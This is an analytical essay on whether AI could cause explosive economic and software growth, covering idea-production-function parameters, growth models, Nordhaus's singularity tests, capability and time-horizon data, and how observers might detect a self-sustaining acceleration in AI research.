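Each simulation has three variants for the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three variants are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 at the computer industry's pace unless some essential tasks always need people.

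Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a number they call Φ, for the variant in which people's share shrinks towards zero. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

Φ · n / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 at the historical pace. With population growing at 1% a year, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although the transition takes centuries. With a constant population it would fall to zero. At the computer industry's pace, Φ is about 2.

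Such a result is very sensitive near the threshold. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ based on the initial rates of automation and growth:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of people's tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed annual improvement in people, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x = 1.7%, Φ is about 1.3 for σ = 0.5, just under 1 for σ = 0.3 and about 0.9 for σ = 0.2. All three values of σ appear in versions from the same year, and the resulting values of Φ fall on both sides of the threshold.

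This matters less than it seems for the next few decades, because weak feedback that starts from slow growth takes a very long time to become visible. In the January version, Φ was 1.40, so growth did explode, but only after 178 years. That figure comes from the blow-up formula 1/(ε · g0), with ε = 0.40 and g0 = 1.4% a year.

### Does the past pace of automation apply to AI?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay by Coey (2026), attributes their disagreement largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but rejects its inputs, arguing that AI became different from earlier automation about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer learning from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker around 2030 and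 the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040.

These expectations require a very sharp break from past rates of automation. If machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, people did 19%. If that share fell by a constant 1.7% a year, it would take 173 years to reach 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 70 years. Reaching 1% in ten years would require a rate of 29% a year, seven times the computer industry's. Automation speeds up in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but it starts from the historical rates. Even their fast scenario therefore assumes that AI is no more disruptive than computers were in the industry that makes them.

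Bayesian Investor relies mainly on METR's series on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. The series covers work on computers, so extending it to robots is a judgement. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a Pentagon-funded race in 2005 showed that they could work. He and Tonetti also list work they expect people to keep for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, but this list is also a judgement. They present their two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix. The historical record supports the slow simulation as a description of automation so far, but it contains no machine that could learn most new tasks by itself.

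### Delay or permanent limit?

Past values of σ come from an economy in which people always did some of the essential tasks. σ matters much less once machines can do every task. Suppose production needs equal amounts of two tasks and neither can replace the other, so σ is zero. A machine can do one unit of the first task per day, or 100 units of the second. With 100 machines on the first task and one on the second, the economy produces 100 units a day. Doubling the number of machines doubles output. But if only people can do the first task, and 100 people each do one unit a day, output stays at 100 units a day however many machines are added.

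The main argument for explosive growth is that if machines can do every task, an economy can build more machines for whichever task limits output, and research keeps improving those machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2023 work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among others, for the possibility that growth explodes once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The counterargument is that some essential input might be hard to automate or expand. Jones and Tonetti's model allows both outcomes, and growth explodes in the variant where machines eventually do every task.

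If people permanently keep some essential tasks, these weak links limit the long-run growth rate. Infinite productivity at 95% of tasks multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 for σ = 0.3, assuming the same amount of labour on each remaining task. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. At the historical pace of automation, growth in this economy would still accelerate for 75 years before slowing, so we could not tell from a long acceleration whether a limit lies ahead.

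The remaining weak links could be things other than human labour. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to adapt. Bayesian Investor also expects limits after 2030, mostly from inputs such as energy. If the economy can expand the supply of a scarce input, the scarcity only delays growth. An essential input in fixed supply eventually limits output if σ stays below 1.

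Compute is the scarce input to AI research that companies can expand. With σ below 1 and abundant AI labour, research effort grows only as fast as the stock of chips, which has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At r = 1, software would also improve 3.3-fold a year, hardly faster than its recent threefold annual improvement. For a lasting acceleration, AI would also have to speed up the production of chips and of the electricity to run them.

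## Why do models that fit the same past disagree about the future?

Two growth models can reproduce the same past exactly and still predict takeoff dates that are years apart. If research effort and technology have both grown smoothly for decades, the historical data contain little information about how technology would respond to a sudden multiplication of effort. Models that differ mainly in this response can therefore fit the data about equally well. Better records would settle some of the disagreements, but not those about conditions that have never existed.

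### The same ratio with different speeds

Suppose software improved steadily by 0.154 a month while research effort grew by 0.111 a month. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 1.386. Chan and co-authors' values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit this record. So do λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, because halving both exponents leaves their ratio, r, unchanged.

But ε also halves, so if AI replaces the human researchers and compute stays fixed, the blow-up date T* = 1 / (ε · g0) is twice as far away.

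| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| ε | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| Technology after 12 months (start = 1) | 26 | 9.9 |
| Technology after 16 months | about 4,100 | 29 |
| Blow-up if AI supplies the same effort as people did | 16.65 months | 33.3 months |
| Blow-up if AI supplies ten times the effort | 0.66 months | 6.6 months |

Increasing effort tenfold multiplies the initial growth rate by 10^λ, which is 25 for λ = 1.40 and 5 for λ = 0.70. The two forecasts then differ by a factor of ten instead of two.

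### Four ways to estimate the exponents

In their 2024 survey, Erdil and colleagues compared four ways of fitting the idea production function. The easiest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, but the result can be badly wrong off the steady growth path. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4. A more careful fit to the same data gives only 0.83, with λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. At those values, efficiency was growing much faster than 23% annual growth in testing could sustain, and its growth rate should have been falling by about 17% of its value each year.

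Linear regression uses the whole series instead of two averages. It relates the logarithm of technology's growth rate to the logarithms of technology and research effort. But a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and American total factor productivity (TFP) fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression for the American economy.

For long series, the researchers prefer maximum likelihood. This method adds random shocks to the equation and chooses the exponents that make the observed series most probable. The result depends on which kinds of shock the modeller allows. A model that allows only small shocks can give biased exponents for a series with a sudden jump, such as that of the chess engine Stockfish, which improved sharply in 2020 when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Where the researchers had only an average growth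 rate, they used Bayesian inference, which narrows a broad starting range of values.

| Series | Method | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP | Maximum likelihood | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |
| Chess | Maximum likelihood | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Image recognition | Bayesian | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
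| SAT solvers | Bayesian | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Bayesian | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The TFP and chess intervals assume normally distributed errors, and the TFP interval also assumes that λ is above zero. Only the SAT solver interval lies entirely above 1. A 95% interval, which is more usual, would be wider.

The Bayesian intervals are less informative than they look. The starting range for r ran from 0.03 to 37, and fitting to a single growth rate narrowed this to a range whose upper end is 3 to 13 times its lower end. But Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which technology and effort typically grow exponentially together. They warn that this choice has a considerable effect, and it probably pulls the fitted r towards the simple ratio.

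The individual exponents are much less certain than r. For image recognition, the median λ is 1.41, with an interval from 0.29 to 6.0, and the median β is 0.99, with an interval from 0.22 to 4.1. These medians are close to Chan and co-authors' values. If we keep r at 1.43 and the initial growth rate at 0.154 a month, raising β from the bottom of its interval to the top shortens the time to blow-up from 67 months to less than four.

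Erdil and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood for long series, Bayesian methods for scarce data, and the ratio of growth rates only for rough calculations. They also advise modellers to test the fit on data they held back and to consult people who know the field. They add that none of these methods helps if the modeller has measured the wrong kind of research or progress.

### Sixty-seven years that count as three

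Even a long series may not separate λ from β. In the American data for 1948 to 2014, TFP and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, because both kept rising. The growth rate looks about the same whether extra researchers helped a great deal while ideas got much harder to find, or both effects were weak.

As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ divides the number of useful observations for each exponent by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Here the divisor is almost 20, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three uncorrelated observations. Matching the precision of 67 uncorrelated observations would take about 1,300 years of data with the same correlation.

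The maximum-likelihood fit gives λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. In chess, the number of tests varied more independently of progress, so both standard errors are below 0.1.

A forecaster could instead take λ from other studies, but those studies disagree. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ that include values from 0.10 to 0.85. It also lists values for the exponent on existing technology that correspond to a β from 0.98 to −0.44. The studies cover different countries and several of them count patents, so they don't all measure the same thing. A 2020 review by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves pooled such estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which is hard to reconcile with a λ of 1.40.

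### Different equations with the same history

The American data don't even rule out a model in which research has no effect. Erdil and colleagues compared their fit with a version in which λ is zero and TFP drifts upwards. The version with research fits slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model 100 times to estimate its uncertainty, λ was negative in six of them.

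They argue that anyone who believes researchers drove American productivity must have reasons other than these two series, but they do not conclude that research is useless. Almost any quantity that rose smoothly after the war would probably fit about as well as the number of researchers. The choice matters a great deal for a takeoff, because if λ is zero, adding a million AI researchers has no effect on productivity.

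When growth has been smooth, past data may also not show how easily labour can replace compute in research, which Whitfill and Wu's model measures with the elasticity σ. If labour and compute have always grown in the same proportion, the model fits the past equally well with any value of σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, 10% more labour raises research effort by 4.9% if σ is 1 and by 4.8% if σ is 0.5. But 900 times as much labour raises research effort 30-fold if σ is 1 and only twofold if σ is 0.5.

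Whitfill and Wu also mention a loss that their equation leaves out. Algorithms that suit small models may work badly in large ones, so some research may only replace algorithms that larger training runs have made obsolete. Data on software progress measure the gain after subtracting this loss. If compute stopped growing, the loss would stop too, and the same research effort would produce faster progress than the fitted equation predicts.

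### Predicting the rest of the series

A model can fit the data used to set its parameters and still predict badly. For chess, Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80% of 255 data points, then calculated how probable the remaining 20% were under the fitted equation. They did the same with λ set to zero, so that efficiency improved regardless of how many tests developers ran. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with research effort as under the version without it.

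They consider this only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% split so that the first part would include the 2020 jump. With an earlier split, both versions would have given such a jump almost no probability, and the comparison would have depended on which happened to allow for slightly larger shocks. So the test supports the claim that effort matters in chess programming, but it can't show whether the equation would have predicted a sudden change.

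Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. The Schumpeterian model did better than the semi-endogenous one in Howitt and Ha's test on American TFP. Roodman's equation for world output was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

A harder test of a takeoff model would be to fit it to a period when research effort grew slowly, then predict a period when effort multiplied. The chess test doesn't do this, because both parts of the series come from the same volunteer project, whose testing grew by an average of 23% a year.

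### From gradual growth to a sudden surge

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship fitted to past data can break down when a government tries to exploit it, an argument now called the Lucas critique. In the usual example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment, so some governments expected to gain jobs by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms came to expect the higher inflation and adjusted wages and prices, and the extra jobs did not last. The old relationship was real, but it depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

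λ may depend on circumstances in a similar way. It summarises how well human laboratories divide up their work and how much they duplicate while they grow by a few percent a year. American research effort has doubled about four and a half times since the 1930s. In Forethought's model, research labour doubles almost ten times on the first day.

Such a surge could lower λ. Human research expanded slowly enough for laboratories to build new instruments and for new fields to open up, and the historical λ reflects both. A million AI researchers starting on the same day would have to share the existing questions and equipment, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Copies of one AI system may also have similar ideas and duplicate more work than people do. If β stays at 1.01, a fall in λ from 1.40 to 1.00 would be enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. The fall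 might be temporary, though, and progress could then still accelerate once equipment caught up.

λ could also be higher for AI than for people. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the researchers who join an expanding field may be less productive than those already in it. The human record then makes extra effort look less useful than it is. An AI company can copy its best system, so the thousandth copy is as able as the first.

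The relationship can also change because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each takes half the compute and people have always improved both at the same pace, so the record shows steady growth. If AI then improves only one of them, a tenfold gain in that process raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and even an infinite gain only doubles it. Progress may accelerate at first and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

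They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other work, perhaps because training data for that work are scarce. A model fitted to algorithmic efficiency could then predict the acceleration correctly and still be wrong about the economy.

Because the past provides so little guidance, modellers rely on judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's report saw no justification for its estimate of λ, the parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. The commenter worried that the formal presentation would lead readers to think the estimates constrain the forecast, but still thought crude estimates were worth sharing if authors stress how crude they are.

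### Waiting times when ε is close to zero

An explosion is certain in the simple model whenever ε is positive, yet the average wait is infinite if ε might be barely above zero. Because T* = 1 / (ε · g0), the wait exceeds t whenever ε lies between zero and 1 / (g0 · t). For a forecaster who is unsure about ε, Li and colleagues show that the probability of a long wait, given that ε is positive, is approximately

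P(T* > t) ≈ c / t, where c = π(0) / (g0 · P(ε > 0))

Here π(0) is the forecaster's probability density for ε at zero. In the example, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1, and c is 8.67 months. The formula then gives a 14% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten, close to the exact figures of 15% and 7.4%.

Because this probability falls only in proportion to 1/t, waits between 10 and 100 years add about 20 months to the average, waits between 100 and 1,000 years add the same again, and so does every later tenfold range, so the average is infinite. A forecaster who simulates the model may not notice, because any finite number of draws has a finite average. But in 1,000 draws that end in an explosion, the longest wait is typically about a thousand years, which alone adds about a year to the average. Repeating the simulation can therefore give a very different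 average, while the median hardly changes.

Li and colleagues find that when the exponents are known, very long waits become exponentially rare, so shocks to progress don't make the average wait infinite.

The median wait is finite but still depends on β. Li and colleagues set β at 1.01 and vary r. Halving β to 0.505 while keeping the same range for r would double every wait. The median would rise from 17.3 to 34.6 months, and the chance of waiting more than five years would rise from 15% to 30%.

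The very long waits have little practical meaning, because growth with a tiny ε looks exponential for decades and software would probably reach its limits first. A forecaster can avoid them by adding a ceiling to the model and estimating how soon progress becomes, say, ten times as fast as today, instead of averaging the dates when an equation reaches infinity.

### What could data or experiments settle?

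A change in the pace of research would help to separate λ from β. If human research effort started to grow twice as fast, at 0.222 a month, the two pairs of exponents in the first table would give different results after a year. Software would have improved 21-fold if λ is 1.40 and 14-fold if λ is 0.70. But published estimates of recent progress range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, so researchers would first have to measure software efficiency far more accurately. The accounts of research inputs that Cunningham and colleagues want from AI companies would also help by showing when effort changed pace.

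More data would also narrow the range for r, but slowly. The chess estimate, based on about eleven years of data, has a standard error of 0.15. To tell an r of 1.1 from an r of 1, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.05. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, that would take nine times as much data, or almost a century of chess programming. Researchers could get there sooner by pooling data from several comparable projects, if those projects had the same r.

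A longer record of the same kind would not separate cause from effect. Developers may put more work into a program when a new method is producing easy gains, which makes effort look more effective than it is. They may also work harder when progress stalls, which makes effort look less effective. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none that they trusted.

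Randomised experiments would solve this problem, because the experimenter decides how much effort each project gets. Ho and Whitfill proposed such an experiment with compute budgets in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A similar test could give comparable research projects 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much AI labour while holding compute fixed. The results would show how far λ falls in a surge, which no record of gradual growth can show. They would apply mainly to the AI systems tested and to projects small enough to repeat.

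β is harder to test. An experiment can show how difficult the next improvements are at today's level of software, and repeating it with each new generation would show whether the difficulty is rising faster than before. But nobody can run it on software a million times as efficient as today's, so a forecast that reaches that far has to assume a value for β.

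## Could the data show that an explosive acceleration had begun?

Forecasters who can't predict an acceleration could still look for signs of one in national statistics or in AI research itself, where they should appear sooner. But spending, staff and computing power are also growing, and in either place this growth can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research.

### Nordhaus's six tests

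In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) derived tests from growth theory that he hoped could be used to track over time whether a singularity was approaching. He counts growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. In an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) applied the tests to American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

In his model, labour and information capital together produce output, and technical progress makes the capital more productive at a constant rate h. If the elasticity of substitution between the two exceeds 1, producers shift towards the improving input and capital's share of income tends to 100%. Output then approaches c · A · K, where K is the stock of capital, A its productivity and c a constant. If the economy invests a share s of its output, output grows at the rate

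h + s · c · A

The growth rate rises exponentially because A does. This is a Type I explosion, so output stays finite at every date. With a fixed labour force, h = 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes off after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%.

| Test | American data | Result | Singularity at the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | |
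| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | |
| Rising capital share of income | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | Around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slowly falling since 1960 | Negative | |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years away |
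| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad rise | Negative | |

The last test addresses the objection that statisticians miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers and software were improving much faster than recorded, the industries that use them would show unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no broad pattern of such gains. He also examined 89 categories of consumer spending and found that those with fast-falling prices took a slightly shrinking share of budgets, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

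Both dates come from extending past trends, so they leave out the acceleration that the tests are meant to detect. Nordhaus also warns that mismeasurement and housing may explain much of the rise in capital's share. In the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change.

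Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. So the tests check whether machines are replacing labour throughout the economy, and they could all come out negative while AI research was speeding itself up inside a few companies.

### The American economy in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of the six tests every month, along with several new ones. It drops two of the others because timely estimates aren't available, and the third, the capital-output ratio, because a singularity could move it in either direction. The ratio might rise at first, if capital piles up before automation raises output much. But in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more, and the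 ratio would fall. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

| Evidence for explosive growth, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
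| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the value of electronics, including suppliers; the highest such share in any industry |

The word "strong" is a little misleading here, because a share that keeps rising at its old pace can qualify. The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulate how it would have varied since then if the trend had stopped in 2010. They count a reading above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence. Both of the strong indicators are continuing earlier upward trends, which Nordhaus found a decade ago, when they implied a singularity about a century away. The Stanford group sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

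A longer record of labour's share suggests an even later date. Post-Labor Investing (2026), a website for investors, cites *Wall Street Journal* figures in which labour's share of national income fell from 58% in 1980 to 51% in late 2025. If that pace continued, the share not going to labour would take about 200 years to reach 80%. At the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, it would take 66 years.

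Labour productivity growth has sped up, from 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by the think tank CSIS. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates growth of 2.7% in 2025 and thinks the economy is starting to benefit from its investment in AI. CSIS finds that the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on during 2020 and 2021. GSFM's investor commentary *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) attributes the faster growth to the building of AI infrastructure, which adds to output but requires little labour.

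TFP should help decide between these explanations, since it leaves out growth that comes from using more capital. The San Francisco Fed, a branch of the American central bank, publishes a version that also removes the effects of workers' skills and the business cycle, as The Overshoot explains. GSFM reports that this measure has been slowing. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) conclude that labour productivity and TFP don't yet provide strong evidence of a shift to faster growth. But they are cautiously optimistic, because the two measures also diverged early in the technology boom of the 1990s, before its benefits became clear. An explosion that started slowly would also be hard to recognise, since even a boom of a percentage point or two is.

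Standard figures may understate American TFP growth. In an article for the International Productivity Monitor (2026), Ahmed Bounfour and his co-authors estimate the error at up to 1.6 percentage points a year. Early in a digital investment boom, firms spend heavily on intangible assets that official statistics partly miss. An error of 1.6 points would exceed the 1.0% a year Nordhaus reported for 2000 to 2014 and could hide a productivity boom, but not growth anywhere near 20%.

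Most of these indicators respond only after AI has changed how the economy produces things. Interest rates could respond earlier, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon. The Stanford researchers classed real interest rates as neutral in their June version and as mild evidence in July. But government borrowing and monetary policy also move interest rates, so a rise isn't enough to show what investors expect from AI.

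### How soon could an ideal observer tell?

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer of the research itself could recognise an acceleration under almost ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each raises the level of software by the same percentage. The average wait between improvements stays constant if progress is steady, but shortens with each improvement if progress accelerates. With ε = 0.39, a 1% improvement shortens the average wait by 0.4%, and a doubling of the level of software shortens it by 24%.

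Individual waits vary far too much for anyone to notice a change of 0.4%, but the changes add up. Suppose each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, which equals ε · log(1 + h) for improvements of size h. After n improvements, the logarithm has risen by n · ℓ. The evidence from all the waits together grows in proportion to ℓ² · n³, so the number of improvements needed for a reliable verdict is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small improvements and a 5% risk of error in either direction, it is approximately

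n ≈ 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

The table gives the exact numbers, with times in months. The last column contains the remaining time with 90% probability.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the verdict | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 | 9.36–10.82 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 | 4.40–6.88 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 |
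| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 |

Small improvements give an earlier warning than doublings because they arrive much more often. After 130 improvements of 1%, software is 3.6 times as good as it was at the start and research runs about 1.66 times as fast. After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good and research runs 11 times as fast.

These numbers come from a preprint, and Li and colleagues present them as illustrations, not forecasts. They use the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 from Chan and co-authors, and the same starting growth rate of 0.154 a month as before. Their observer knows the normal pace of improvement and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. Any acceleration begins with the first observation. The observer sees every improvement when it happens and makes a single decision.

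A real observer would have to estimate the normal pace from the same data. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that this takes about 1.6 times as many improvements as when the pace is known, although they haven't proved it. For improvements of 1%, the observer would need about 207 and would have roughly seven and a half months left. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations can reliably detect it. An observer who checks after every improvement also needs a stricter standard of evidence, since each check is another chance of a false alarm. The calculation also doesn't cover an acceleration that starts at an unknown date in the middle of the record.

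It is also hard to say what counts as an improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues point out that these manuscripts are not 722 independent, verified discoveries. Outsiders mostly see AI research through new models and papers, often months after the work. If they see only a coarser version of the ideal observer's record, they can't do better than that observer, but they might with other information, such as how a laboratory uses its AI systems.

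Even if the data showed early on that an explosive acceleration had begun, it might be too late to act. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the model's singularity. If improvements come as doublings and ε is 0.39, it has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In Li and colleagues' example, that wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would have less than a 95% chance even if it started immediately.

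### Capability scores, task lengths and laboratory reports

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is one of the best available records of AI progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before. A September 2026 update puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index's growth therefore sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

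Since 2024, the index has risen at about the pace we would expect without further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues convert a tripling of software efficiency into about seven points on the index, and they treat a tripling of training compute as equivalent. If both triple every year, the index rises by about 14 points a year.

Now suppose AI had taken over all software research a year ago. Training runs keep growing at the same pace, but the compute available for research stays fixed. The expected pace of the index today depends on ε:

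| | ε | Points a year at the start | Points a year after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and co-authors | 0.39 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Forethought | 0.05 | 14.3 | 14.7 |

The index's record is evidence against the first case but not the second, because an increase of 0.4 points a year is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's two published estimates. The index could also miss an acceleration in efficiency if more efficient training stopped producing more capable models, for example because capability had a hard ceiling.

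METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete half the time, look more like an acceleration. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR reported a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. However, a correction two months later reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

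METR's measurements become unreliable just where an acceleration would be easiest to see. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours after a year, which is more than three working weeks. To keep up, METR would need tasks that take skilled people weeks.

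A shrinking doubling time doesn't require feedback either. Once an AI system can complete half of the tasks at any length, its horizon is infinite by definition. The horizon can therefore rise sharply while research continues at its usual pace.

AI companies can observe their own research directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. It has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

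These two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before. Research would be only 35% faster, because 1/0.74 is about 1.35. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. In practice, the work AI leads still takes time and people still supervise it, so a rapid rise in AI's share can precede any large change in speed.

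As a measure of speed, OpenAI's count of agent workdays has the same weakness. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI itself mentions two complications: its compute increased over the same period, and people still steer the work.

### Telling feedback from larger inputs

In the idea production function, technological progress speeds up whenever λ times the growth rate of research effort exceeds β times the growth rate of technology. A company can cause this by hiring people and buying chips. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and research effort triples every year, so software also triples every year. If investors then pay for effort to grow fourfold a year, software progress gradually rises to fourfold a year. As a result, the capability index gains almost two extra points a year, even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

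Steady progress doesn't rule out feedback either. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can more than double the speed of progress, and the growth rate can still be constant.

The observation that would separate the two is a rise in the growth rate while outside inputs stay fixed, the self-sustaining acceleration of Cunningham and colleagues. In the simple model, if the number of human researchers and the stock of compute stay constant while software efficiency triples, the growth rate changes by a factor of 3^(−β) if AI does none of the research, and 3^ε if AI does all of it:

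| | AI does no research | AI does all research |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and co-authors' parameters | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Forethought's parameters | 0.76 | 1.06 |

Without help from AI, progress should slow noticeably, so steady growth would be good evidence of strong feedback, though it couldn't show that the feedback was strong enough for an acceleration. Under Forethought's parameters, observers would need to measure a 6% change in the growth rate to confirm an acceleration.

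No leading laboratory is likely to freeze its staff and compute to run this test. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that limits on electricity or capital may slow compute growth, which would provide a rough version of the test. If software progress didn't slow then too, feedback would become a more plausible explanation, unless hiring had sped up.

Until then, an observer has to estimate how much of the growth came from staff and compute, and subtract that from the total. This requires data from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Two of them write in a METR note that companies have released much useful data over the past six months but could release far more. They still can't rule out a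 long and rapid acceleration.

A laboratory could also test part of the loop directly. It could give comparable research teams the same staff and compute, assign an older AI model to some and a newer one to the others, and measure how much faster the teams with the newer model progressed. Dividing that speedup by the gap between the two models on the capability index would give a measured figure to replace the rough estimate of 9% per point. The laboratory could then compare the new figure with the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for a self-sustaining acceleration.
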